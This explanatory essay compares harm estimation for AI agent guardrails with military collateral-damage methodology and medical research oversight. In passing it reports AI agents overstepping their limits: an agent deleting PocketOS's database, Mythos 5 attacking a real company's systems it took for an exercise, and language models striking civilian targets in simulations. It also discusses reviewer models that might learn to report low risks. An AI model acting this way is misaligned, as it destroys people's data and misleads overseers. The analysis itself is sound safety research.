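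Bengio and colleagues tested their methods on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Ten hidden yes-or-no values determined each lever's average reward, so there were 1,024 possible theories. The machine exploded if a reward exceeded a set level, which made the most rewarding levers the most dangerous. The agent could pull a lever up to 25 times per game, and the researchers ran 10,000 games with different limits and values of α.

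With α near zero, the guardrail rejected "almost all actions" (the paper gives no exact percentage), even under looser limits. There were few explosions but also little reward. The first method was similarly cautious, although its assumption of independent data was false here. With α near one, the guardrail rarely rejected an action and the machine often exploded. Values in between performed much like the average, sometimes better and sometimes worse.

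These intermediate settings probably had no useful guarantee. If all 1,024 theories start out equally likely, the proof guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.001. The settings with a meaningful guarantee in this experiment therefore seem to have been the ones that refused nearly everything. Such a guardrail is useless however safe it looks, so *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that gives zero to a filter that refuses everything.

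Even a guardrail given the true theory allowed many explosions when the limit was 10%. If every pull carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 pulls would be 93%. Similarly, an agent that made 100 independent file deletions, each at the 0.75% threshold, would have about a 53% chance of destroying at least one file that someone needed. An operator who cares about the whole session needs a limit for the session as well as for each action.

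### The Scientist AI programme

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed building such a predictor, called Scientist AI, and using it as a guardrail for other AI systems, including powerful agents. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit organisation in Montreal, in June 2025 to develop it.

The programme's main result so far is a formal argument, without experiments, that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose first labelling the training data to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". The predictor could then learn from what people write without adopting their goals or taking their claims as fact. They also forbid any training signal that depends on what happens after the predictor answers. A reviewer rewarded for keeping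 users happy might learn to report low risks, but this predictor's training would not reward it for doing so.

The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the logarithm of the odds of harm by a set amount or more. On this scale, raising the probability of harm from 0.001% to 0.1% counts about the same as raising it from 1% to 50%. The rule is therefore stricter about small risks than a rule based on the increase in percentage points. The rule also depends on inaction being the safe choice, which may not be true for an agent halfway through moving a database.

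The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor to the product of two numbers. The first is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training error. The second is the most that training could multiply that share. If the share were one in a billion and training multiplied it by at most 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. But nobody can compute either number directly in practice, so the case that the chance is low depends on informal arguments that both numbers are small.

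Those arguments concern harms that require many coordinated errors. In one example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 critical turns with each of 100 users before the harm occurred. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 occurring would be 10 to the power of −20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence.

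Deleting PocketOS's database took one command, so a single wrong estimate could have allowed it. The 2026 argument explicitly excludes honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it addresses an estimator's conflict of interest much more than its ordinary errors. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be true of hidden goals, but the slot-machine experiment shows a trade-off between preventing harm and getting anything done.

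Current language models already have some of the consistency such a predictor needs. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, then separately for the probability of each hidden cause and of the event given each cause. The second set of answers should combine to give the first, just as the two theories about the folder combine to 3.09%. The direct and combined estimates differed by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

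Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so an operator could use a gap as a warning without knowing the right answer. But consistent answers can still be wrong. The true probabilities in the test also all lay between 10% and 90%, so it provides little evidence about a 0.2% risk.

LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core parts of the system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for other companies' models.

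### Whether a predictor can have no goals

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that a system that answers questions in a persistent world is already an agent, and that its answers are its actions. LawZero treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. It wants to increase intelligence while restricting the other two. On that view, whether the predictor chooses answers for their effects matters more than whether it counts as an agent.

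A prediction can affect the outcome even if the predictor has no goals. For example, a user who hears that a deletion has a 30% chance of causing harm may make a backup, which makes the prediction wrong. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) counts this among the basic problems with the idea of an oracle. Bengio and colleagues have the predictor account for the effect of releasing its answer. If several answers would each come true if released, separate software chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, perhaps preferring the safest.

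Hidden goals might still arise by accident. Bengio and colleagues accept that part of a predictor's internal reasoning might never appear in its stated explanations. They also say that outsiders could not easily verify from the predictor's answers alone that its training met the required conditions. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the argument, but the search could not prove it even if it found none.

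*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems that limit what any filter can catch, and raises the question of why anyone would use an untrusted agent if the guardrail has to be as intelligent as the agent. One possible answer is that a predictor does not plan or carry out work, so something else must propose the actions. In the 2026 design, auditable software under the predictor's control proposes them, but the design's safety argument does not cover agents built this way.

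### Scoring whether an action can be undone

A guardrail can score how reversible an action is instead of estimating the probability of harm. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) has a person write down how to undo each action an agent can take. A fully reversible action gets a score close to 1, and one with a partial remedy, such as cancelling a booking for a fee, gets a lower score. Irreversible actions and those with effects outside the system get 0. A sequence of actions gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the guardrail blocks anything below 0.80.

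In the file example, the agent could be allowed to move the folder to an archive, but it could not delete the only copy, however low the probability of harm. Claude Code's default rules would also block that deletion. The written scores make each refusal easy to explain. But if the person classed all email as an outside effect, the agent could not send any.

Kang and colleagues tested the rule with six models on simulated airline, retail and telecom customer service, with 150 runs for each combination of model and service. Average task scores rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, four models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the two strongest got worse. Only one model improved on retail tasks, and gpt-oss-120B's score there fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measured task success, not how much harm the rule prevented, and some of the gains may have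 come simply from blocking more actions.

### Who defines harm and sets the limit

Bengio and colleagues say that people should define harm and set the acceptable level of risk, because both are value judgments. They admit that choosing the right definition is very difficult, but think an imperfect one can still work because it affects only the guardrail, not the predictor's training. The predictor can also evaluate several readings of a written definition and refuse when a plausible reading implies harm.

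Treating harm as a yes-or-no event hides some of these judgments. If the event is "someone loses a needed file", a lost invoice counts as much as a lost contract. The basic rule also leaves out benefits, so an action that could save a life faces the same limit as one that saves 300 dollars. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes having the predictor estimate benefits too, with independent checks around it, but someone would still have to decide how much each benefit counts.

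An honest predictor would stop an operator from understating a risk, but the operator could still set the limit at its own break-even point, which leaves out its customers' losses. An outsider could require a stricter limit but would also have to control α, because the folder deletion would pass even a 0.75% limit if α were 0.2.

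## Military practice: collateral damage estimates and proportionality

Armies also weigh a benefit against harm to people who had no say in the decision, and some have written down in detail who estimates the harm and who may accept the result. They start from proportionality, the law-of-war rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The attacking side estimates the harm and applies the rule before the strike. Courts, investigators and the public can judge the decision only afterwards, usually with less information.

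### The rule and whom it binds

The main written source of the rule is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Articles 51(5)(b) and 57 prohibit an attack if the attacker may expect it to cause civilian deaths, injuries or damage that would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that the rule is also customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty, and that it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

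The rule's customary status matters because neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. In roundtable papers published by IIHL (2021), a humanitarian law institute in Italy, a speaker from the Israeli military noted in a personal capacity that customary law is widely thought to require certain precautions before an attack. But states disagree about the exact scope and wording of those duties.

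Article 57, which Queguiner quotes, places the duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". According to the outline by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they must verify that the target is lawful and choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses. They must also warn civilians unless circumstances do not permit it, and cancel the attack if it turns out to be prohibited. The duty to estimate harm therefore continues after a plan is approved.

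Because the rule concerns expected harm, the death toll alone cannot show whether an attack broke it. The ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive casualties. Lawyers often call this the reasonable commander standard. *Disproportionate Confusion About Proportionality*, published by the American advocacy institute JINSA, argues that critics must therefore focus on the decision to attack and not on its outcome. That is a fair reading of the legal test, but the attacker holds most of the evidence about what it knew and hoped to gain.

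The standard does not excuse an honest estimate that ignores the evidence, so the agent's sincerity in the Mythos 5 incident would be largely irrelevant. Fresh instances of the same model recognised most of the evidence as real, which suggests that an agent using the information reasonably would have reached a different answer.

### What counts as harm, and how much is excessive

Lawyers still disagree about which harms belong in the estimate. Experts convened by the ICRC agreed that inconvenience, stress and fear do not count. They debated whether to count serious mental illness such as post-traumatic stress disorder, and several saw no reason to exclude it. The ICRC also lists economic losses and displacement as disputed harms, and cites a US manual under which commanders need not consider temporary disruptions to civilian life. Under similar exclusions, the 30-hour outage that PocketOS's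 customers suffered might not count.

The same experts discussed an enemy command post on the ground floor of a building with 20 to 30 civilians inside. The commander has ruled out a guided bomb because the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and has sent special forces instead. The enemy then discovers the operation, which puts the soldiers in much greater danger. Several experts thought the bomb would still be unlawful, and nobody argued otherwise. Calling off the raid would save the soldiers whether or not the bomb fell, so their safety was not an advantage of bombing. An agent that runs into trouble halfway through a task can make the same mistake if it counts rescuing its plan as a benefit of a more harmful step.

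Choosing between methods of attack is harder when they put different people at risk. Bohrer and Osiel describe a commander who can bombard a town from the air or send troops to take it house by house. Bombardment is safer for the soldiers but much more dangerous for the residents. A forecast of deaths among soldiers and residents would help the commander, but someone would still have to judge how many civilian lives one soldier's safety is worth.

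The word "excessive" gives little guidance on such questions. Wright attended a course for US Army lawyers in 2007 and asked a panel whether there was any consensus on the word's meaning. The panelists, an Israeli military planner, an ICRC adviser and an American commentator, gave answers ranging from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely unreasonable.

### Five levels of analysis

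The US armed forces have a standard procedure for estimating collateral damage, the part of the proportionality judgement that they can calculate. *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, sets it out. The Pentagon has released the instruction in redacted form and since replaced it with a classified version. Under the procedure, a technical group publishes tables of weapon effects, trained analysts apply them to the target, and a commander decides whether to strike.

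The analyst first confirms that someone has positively identified the target, then looks for civilians and protected objects within the weapon's reach. If there are any, the analyst considers whether a different weapon or method would spare them and still accomplish the mission. If none would, the analyst estimates how many casualties the attack will cause. The commander then judges whether the harm is excessive and whether the decision must go to a higher level of command.

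The tables give each weapon a collateral effects radius, which combines the reach of the blast and fragments with the likely error in the weapon's aim and in the target's position. The analyst uses this radius to draw a hazard area around the target. If the area contains no civilian objects, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise the analyst moves to the next level, where tighter restrictions on the attack usually shrink the area.

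| Level | What the analyst assumes | What a low estimate permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost any conventional weapon in the US arsenal | An attack without tactical restrictions |
| 2 | A precision-guided weapon | An attack with such a weapon |
| 3 | A particular type of weapon and fuze | An attack with that weapon and fuze |
| 4 | Usually a warhead that explodes underground or inside the target | An attack under those conditions |
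| 5 | Some civilians remain at risk, so the analyst estimates casualties | An attack if the estimate is within a set limit, perhaps only by day or by night |

Some targets always need a Level 5 analysis. These include buildings with both military and civilian uses, and places where the enemy is holding people as human shields.

People can still be at risk when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the radius is the distance at which a person standing in the open has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound, so someone just outside it could still face a risk of almost 10%. At Level 4, the limit is less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings. The radii in the tables depend partly on someone's judgment that a 10% risk was acceptable.

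The restrictions also have drawbacks. Burying a warhead before it explodes contains the fragments but throws up debris, and may fail to destroy the target. Exploding it in the air protects buildings from the blast but is more dangerous for people outdoors. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that each added restriction can increase the risk to the mission and to their own forces. The commander therefore has to weigh both of these risks against the risk of collateral damage, which is the only one the tables measure.

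### How an analyst estimates casualties

At Level 5, the analyst calculates a casualty estimate for each affected building or open area:

casualties = (affected floor area in square feet / 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25. For people indoors, it is 1.0 if any part of the building lies in the inner half of the radius and 0.25 if the building lies only in the outer half.

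Suppose a two-storey apartment building near the target measures 50 by 40 feet, for a total floor area of 4,000 square feet. Half of that area, 2,000 square feet, lies inside the hazard area, all in the outer half of the radius, where the casualty factor is 0.25. If the tables list six people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is 2 × 6 × 0.25, or three casualties. If they list two people per 1,000 square feet by day, the estimate is one. Moving the aimpoint slightly closer, so that a corner of the building fell within the inner half, would raise the factor to 1 and the estimates to at least 12 and four.

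The analyst adds up the figures for all the buildings and open areas, adds any human shields and any casualties expected from hazards such as a chemical leak, and rounds up. The commander then receives separate totals for day, night and special events such as a market.

This estimate is more explicit than any provided by the reviewer models described earlier. An investigator can see which population figure the analyst used and later find out whether it was wrong. But the formula gives a single number without a range, so the commander may easily forget how uncertain the inputs are.

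### What the calculation leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that neither analysts nor commanders should mistake the numbers for "ground truth, an exact science, or flawless data". The method assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out secondary explosions, such as those from an ammunition store. It also leaves out people walking or driving past, unless someone can predict their presence with reasonable certainty.

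The analyst may also be working from old information. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) told commands to use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested that the area had changed. Under the 2015 version, an analyst without an image from the last 90 days has to tell the commander about the added risk. The commander, who may be in a hurry, then has to judge that risk.

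When time is short, aircrew or observers on the ground can make a quicker estimate, often verbally. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded method that can increase the risk. Their instruction also exempts many directly aimed weapons, such as tank guns and aircraft cannon, because the danger to civilians comes from where the rounds land, not from the size of the explosion. The law of proportionality still applies to the use of these weapons.

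Perhaps the most serious limitation is that the five levels cannot correct the misidentification of a target, which a footnote reports is the cause of most collateral damage incidents. The analyst starts by assuming that the target is what the attacker thinks it is. If the attacker has mistaken a family home for a command post, the analyst may count the neighbours and leave out the family. Mythos 5 made a similar error when it took a real company's systems for part of an exercise, and an accurate estimate of the damage to its intended target would not have helped.

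### The casualty cut-off value

Until 2018, the limit at Level 5 was the non-combatant and civilian casualty cut-off value, or NCV. The Defense Secretary or the President normally set it for an operation, but regional commanders could set one if neither had. If the casualty estimate was no higher than the cut-off for at least one time of day, the target was "5 Low" and the attack was restricted to that time. If every estimate exceeded the cut-off, the target was "5 High" and needed approval from the Defense Secretary or the President, unless they had delegated that power.

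In the example above, a cut-off of one would have allowed an attack by day but not by night. A cut-off of zero would have sent the decision to Washington, and a cut-off of three would have let the local commander attack at either time. The cut-off changes who is entitled to decide, but not the building, the weapon or the expected casualties.

The number therefore could not show whether an attack was lawful. With a cut-off of ten, an attack expected to kill two civilians might be unlawful if it would achieve almost nothing, and one expected to kill 12 might be lawful if it would achieve a great deal, though it would need senior approval. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the method neither limits nor increases a commander's rights and obligations under the law of war. The cut-off also applied to each target separately, so a campaign of 200 strikes could stay within a cut-off of five while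 the estimates added up to 1,000 casualties.

The number's history helps explain how the two ideas became confused. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer, told the trade publication Defense Daily that it came from an attempt to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar in October 2001. A military lawyer stopped the strike because the four people around him might have been civilians, although Gersten was convinced they were bodyguards. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, then looked for numbers that would settle such arguments in advance. The limit was 30 in Iraq in 2003. It was zero for most targets during much of the Obama administration, until the rules were relaxed in late 2016.

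Gersten says commanders wanted the number partly to stop lawyers from second-guessing them, which is close to the opposite of an outside check. Referring decisions upward did not always provide an outside check either. Gersten says that during the campaign against Islamic State he sometimes woke General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for a cut-off of 15, and Austin told him every time to do what he thought best. Austin may have had good reason to trust his subordinate, but a superior who approves every request adds little to the estimate, and senior officers can come to approve requests out of habit, as users of coding agents can.

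The Pentagon dropped cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired general, argues that a limit of zero is far stricter than the law and backfires, because a longer campaign gives a group such as Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replies that without a number, or something like it, nothing forces commanders to discuss how many civilian casualties they will accept. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian harm, sees strong evidence that lower cut-offs led to fewer civilian deaths. Commanders with a low cut-off may also have had generally more cautious orders, so the cut-offs may not explain the whole reduction.

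Both sides could be right. A fixed number is a poor measure of proportionality because it doesn't account for the value of the target, but it can still be a useful warning. Dropping the number did not change the legal duty, but it removed one automatic reason to consult someone else.

### Whether experts agree on the weights

If commanders and lawyers broadly agreed on how much civilian harm is excessive, it would matter less who made the decision. Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether they agree in *Unreliable protection*. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, the participants were 289 academic experts in law and moral philosophy from 11 countries, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 American citizens. The researchers gave them two military scenarios and asked how much civilian harm would be legitimate in each.

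Statman and colleagues assessed the reliability of experts' judgements by whether experts gave similar answers, changed their answers when relevant facts changed, and resisted bias. The academics and officers understood the principle of proportionality in the abstract and, unlike the ordinary citizens, responded well to changes in relevant facts. But neither group agreed enough for the researchers to call its judgements reasonably convergent. In both groups, Americans' answers differed substantially from non-Americans'.

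This disagreement was mainly about how much weight to give civilian harm relative to military value. The participants were judging how much harm would be acceptable in a given scenario, not predicting what a bomb would do, so more accurate forecasts would not have led them to agree. Sulitzeanu-Kenan compares the missing element to a coefficient that would convert military value into a permitted number of civilian casualties. The researchers had hoped to find it with the help of experts but could not.

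When asked hypothetical questions, Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian casualties than American officers did. Their answers do not show how either army behaves in a war. *Study Reveals*, the source of this result, is also an Israeli institute's account of research that one of its own fellows helped lead.

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* reports a separate experiment in which 331 legal experts who judged targeted killings also responded to facts that ought to matter. This suggests that the earlier experts' sensitivity to facts was not due to chance. But an expert who responds sensibly to each change in the facts can still start from a much higher or lower number than a colleague. An entirely consistent reviewer could therefore approve a set of attacks when an equally consistent colleague would have stopped half of them.

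The researchers draw different lessons from this. In a follow-up, *In Bello Proportionality*, three of them doubt that experts can give soldiers much practical guidance and propose thinking about proportionality in terms of the virtues of the person deciding. Amichai Cohen, a law scholar at the Israel Democracy Institute, would focus on how the military reached its decision and how it investigated the harm afterwards. Cohen's proposal is easier to check, because an outsider can find out whether anyone looked for civilians, considered another weapon or counted the dead afterwards, even if they cannot say whether seven deaths were too many.

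### Predicted and actual deaths

Forecasts, unlike weights, can improve with feedback, but only if someone learns what happened. On 17 March 2017, a US aircraft bombed a building in the al-Jadidah district of Mosul to kill two snipers. The Pentagon's investigation found that the bomb set off explosives Islamic State had placed there, and that more than 100 civilians died. According to documents that Defense Daily describes, the commander who approved the strike did not know that civilians were in the building. The investigating officer concluded that the commander would not have approved the strike if he had known.

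Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days, and the documents conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians. The standard method could not have supplied the missing information because it leaves out secondary explosions. A low estimate does not prove that an attack was careful, since whether the commander acted reasonably depends on what he could have found out as well as what he knew.

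One strike cannot show how often the estimates fail. The closest thing to a comparison for the wider campaign is the journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal's on-the-ground investigation of 103 airstrikes in northern Iraq, carried out for the New York Times in 2016 and 2017. They found that about one in five had killed civilians, 31 times the rate the US-led coalition acknowledged. They compared deaths with the coalition's later admissions, not with its forecasts, most of which are secret. But for part of that period the cut-off for most targets was zero, so planners presumably expected many of those strikes to kill no civilians. The areas the journalists could reach may not have been typical, though only a very unusual sample would explain a gap that large.

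Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting specialist who later advised the Dutch group PAX, says that the military does not check its predictions against actual deaths. He told Defense Daily that it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015 and no longer talks to victims and witnesses as it used to. The Pentagon replied that it routinely updates its method with analysis of weapons and strikes, but that so many things affect civilian casualties that statistics on a single estimation tool are generally not practical. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed, saying that such statistics were practical and necessary given the differences already observed between predicted and actual damage.

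Failing to record civilian deaths can lead to more of them. Suppose an army forecasts no civilian deaths for each of 1,000 strikes, and 200 of the strikes kill civilians. If the army confirms only ten of these cases, its forecasts seem to be wrong 1% of the time instead of 20%. Analysts then have no reason to correct the population tables that caused the errors. Commanders who think the forecasts are right 99% of the time may also approve attacks they would have refused had they known the figure was 80%, and the resulting deaths will mostly go unrecorded too.

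The missing cases are unlikely to be a random sample. Finding people killed in a collapsed house requires digging through it, and an army that has left the area may never do so. Some dead civilians may also be recorded as fighters. In five studies, Danielson and colleagues (2024) found that people tend to assume unknown bystanders in a combat zone are enemies, which makes them less concerned about collateral damage. If a planner and an investigator both make that assumption, the investigator will confirm the planner's mistake.

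Poor information can also make the estimates too high. Garlasco recalls using old census figures for Iraq in 2003, and points out that planners who overestimate the number of civilians may avoid attacks they could safely make. Without a record of outcomes, nobody can tell whether overestimates or underestimates are more common.

### Rules and thresholds since 2021

The Pentagon tried to build a better system. In 2022, Austin, by then Defense Secretary, approved a plan to reduce civilian harm that created a centre to study it. A formal instruction followed in December 2023. But in March 2025, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon, under Austin's successor Pete Hegseth, was moving to close the centre and the office that oversaw the policy. Closing them would remove people whose job was to find out when the estimates had been wrong and who did not answer for the success of any particular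 strike. It would not change the law or the estimation tables.

Reports about Israel's campaign in Gaza show what can happen when an army raises its thresholds for civilian deaths. In April 2024, the magazine +972 quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said that, early in the war, the army accepted 15 to 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas fighter and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. They also said an AI system called Lavender helped select the fighters, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target. The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants and said its analysts examined each target independently.

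The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order of 7 October 2023 had allowed mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after that day's Hamas attack but said it had continued to follow the law. The newspaper also reported that officers often estimated the number of civilians in a building from phone use in the surrounding area. Phone data can be better than an old census, which is why Garlasco had worked on using them. But a neighbourhood average is a poor guide to how many people are in one building where several displaced families are sheltering.

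If these accounts are right, the higher threshold and the weaker estimate made each other worse. An officer with a threshold of zero has to find out whether a building holds anyone, while an officer allowed to risk 20 lives has less need to know whether it holds five people or 15. A higher threshold can therefore lead officers to put less effort into the estimate, even though the two are separate in principle.

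### AI in targeting

Software already does part of US collateral damage estimation. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that its current tool had made the process more streamlined and automated. Language models may come to influence more of the decision. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists US military projects that use or may use them, including Thunderforge, a system for drafting plans and testing them in simulated wars. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts for agents that would support work including planning and targeting.

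Drinkall tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 in 90 simulated crises across three parts of the world. The models made decisions for the countries involved over several rounds. Drinkall counted how often the models attacked civilian targets and gave the models' attacks a simulated casualty value, modelled on the military cut-off.

All three models attacked civilian objects, which the law forbids however large the military advantage. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 such attacks per simulation and Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. The average casualty value was 28.4 for Llama and 17.6 for Gemini. Across the models, this value rose from 16.5 in the early rounds to 27.7 in the late ones, so testing only a model's first decision would have made the model look more restrained than it was.

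Developers have since replaced these models, and Drinkall used public versions without any military training, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems. The test also measured how much harm the models would accept, not whether they could predict it. A cautious model could do well without being able to tell how many people were in a building. Drinkall concludes that when an army chooses a model, it also chooses a level of legal and moral risk. Sun and colleagues found that models differ in their attitudes to risk in tasks such as drone flying, which is consistent with this conclusion.

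An analyst's formula at least keeps the estimate separate from the decision. A language model that recommends a plan of attack may combine the forecast, the weights and the choice in one paragraph. If it does, a commander who disagrees with the recommendation can't find the assumption that produced it. The army could avoid this by having the model fill in only the casualty worksheet and leaving the weights and the choice to people, as with a reviewer model that reports only a probability.

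### What carries over to software agents

Companies could probably learn most from the first level of the American procedure, which assumes the worst case by drawing a hazard area large enough for almost any weapon in the arsenal. A company could likewise start by assuming that an agent will use all the access its login details allow. For the token in the PocketOS incident, the hazard area would have included every database in the company's Railway account. The estimated harm would have been "high" before anyone guessed the agent's intentions, and the company could have lowered the estimate by issuing a token with narrower permissions.

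The later levels suggest that a reviewer should be able to attach conditions to an action, not just allow or block it. Timing an attack for daytime to spare people in a crowded apartment block is like allowing a deletion only after a backup, or delaying a database change until customers have gone home. Companies could also set a threshold above which a more senior person must review the risk, provided that person sometimes refuses. But in armies, the decision stays within the chain of command, and nobody involved in making it represents the civilians at risk.

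The proportionality threshold itself should not be applied to a company's AI agent. The law of war permits an attacker to kill some civilians without their consent if the expected military advantage is great enough. A company may not destroy a stranger's records just because it expects to save more money than the stranger loses. In the file example, the customers could reasonably demand a veto or compensation, and the law of proportionality gives civilians in a war neither.

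Companies also have less excuse than militaries for a poor estimate. An agent can often ask who owns a file, try a command on a copy and keep a backup, while a commander usually cannot ask residents whether they are home or rehearse the attack on a copy of the town, and cannot reverse the deaths it causes. The company can also record what the agent did and hear from customers within hours if something is missing, although people who aren't customers may never learn that their data has leaked.

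A full casualty analysis may take hours, which is reasonable before a bombing but impossible before every action of an agent that takes thousands a day. A company would have to automate the first levels and save the careful analysis for the few actions that fail them. A court can try a commander for an unreasonable estimate but cannot try an agent, so the duty to estimate reasonably would have to fall on the people who deployed or built the agent.

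## Medical practice: ethics committees, monitoring boards and regulators

In an army, everyone who estimates civilian harm before a strike serves the side that hopes to gain from it. In medical research, the party with the most to gain also drafts the estimate of harm, but people outside the project can refuse permission, watch the results and press for the work to stop. These outsiders act at different times and see different evidence.

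| Stage | Who judges | Main evidence | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The sponsor, often a drug company, and the investigators who run the trial | Laboratory tests, animal tests and earlier trials | Design the trial or drop the idea |
| Ethics review | An ethics committee | The sponsor's plan and supporting documents | Approve, require changes or refuse |
| Consent | Each participant | A consent form and a conversation | Join or decline, and leave later |
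| Monitoring | A data monitoring board | Results so far, split by treatment | Recommend changing or stopping the trial |
| Approval | A drug regulator | The finished trials | Approve, set conditions or refuse |

### The American rule and its origins

Americans call an ethics committee an institutional review board, or IRB. Section 46.111 of the federal research regulations (eCFR) lets a board approve a study only if its risks are "reasonable in relation to anticipated benefits, if any, to subjects" and to the importance of the knowledge it may produce. The researchers must also minimise the risks, for example by using a scan the patient needs anyway. The board counts only what the research adds, so if everyone in a cancer trial would have had surgery regardless, the dangers of surgery don't count against the trial. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2014)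 sets the same test for research under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator.

The test derives from the Belmont Report of 1979. In 1974, Congress created the commission that wrote it, after the exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment was available. HHS's *Read the Belmont Report* asks boards to distinguish the probability of a harm from its size, because people use "high risk" for both, and to check an investigator's estimates against known facts and other studies. The commission thought that numbers would rarely be available and called "balancing" risks and benefits a metaphor. It accepted that society's gain in knowledge could justify some risk, but gave special weight to effects on the participants and ruled out brutal treatment whatever the benefit.

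A board needs at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest may answer the board's questions but may not take part in the review. Hospital or university officials can block a study that the board has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has refused, even if the institution wants the research. In Claude Code, by contrast, the user can lift many of the reviewer's blocks.

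Investigators need the board's agreement before changing an approved plan, unless the change is needed to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. The board normally reviews riskier studies at least once a year while participants are still receiving the treatment, and it can suspend or end a study that has caused unexpected serious harm.

### Judging each procedure separately

Most trials combine treatment with measurement. *Informed consent in paediatric critical care research* gives examples from intensive care, where a drug or a ventilator setting may help the child, while downloading data from a monitor only helps answer the research question. A board that adds up the benefits and risks of the whole trial may approve a dangerous test because the drug is promising.

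Component analysis, a method by the bioethicists Charles Weijer and Paul Miller, prevents this by judging each procedure separately. *The risk-benefit task of research ethics committees* sets out its conditions. A procedure that may help the participant must be consistent with competent care, and its risks must be reasonable in relation to its potential benefits to that person. There must also be clinical equipoise, meaning that experts honestly disagree about which treatment is best. A procedure that serves only the research must carry as little risk as sound science allows, and the knowledge it yields must justify the remaining risk. Such procedures may expose children and other vulnerable people to at most slightly more than minimal risk.

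Suppose a trial gives 1,000 heart patients a new drug and takes a sample of heart tissue from each for research. The investigators expect the drug to prevent 20 deaths and cause five, and the sampling to cause four serious injuries. The patients could have the drug without the sampling, so the 20 deaths prevented cannot justify the sampling, even though they outnumber the nine deaths and injuries expected from the trial as a whole. If a blood test would answer the same research question, the board should allow the drug and refuse the tissue samples.

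*Does benefit justify research with children?* points out that a trial can offer a child some benefit and still be wrong if the child would have received much better care outside it. Judging the trial means comparing its benefit with what the participant would otherwise get, which the investigator's list of benefits may leave out.

### Who watches the results

A doctor in a trial sees only a few of the patients. In a blinded trial, neither the doctor nor the patient knows who is receiving the drug, so that their hopes do not affect the results. The sponsor usually doesn't know either. A data monitoring board, made up of doctors and statisticians who do not run the trial, sees the unblinded results, with deaths and injuries listed by treatment group. A separate statistician prepares these results for the board, and the sponsor's staff leave the meeting before the board discusses them.

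The board is less independent than this suggests. The sponsor usually appoints and pays its members, and normally makes the final decision after hearing their recommendation. Many small trials have no board, because the federal rule requires monitoring of safety data only "when appropriate".

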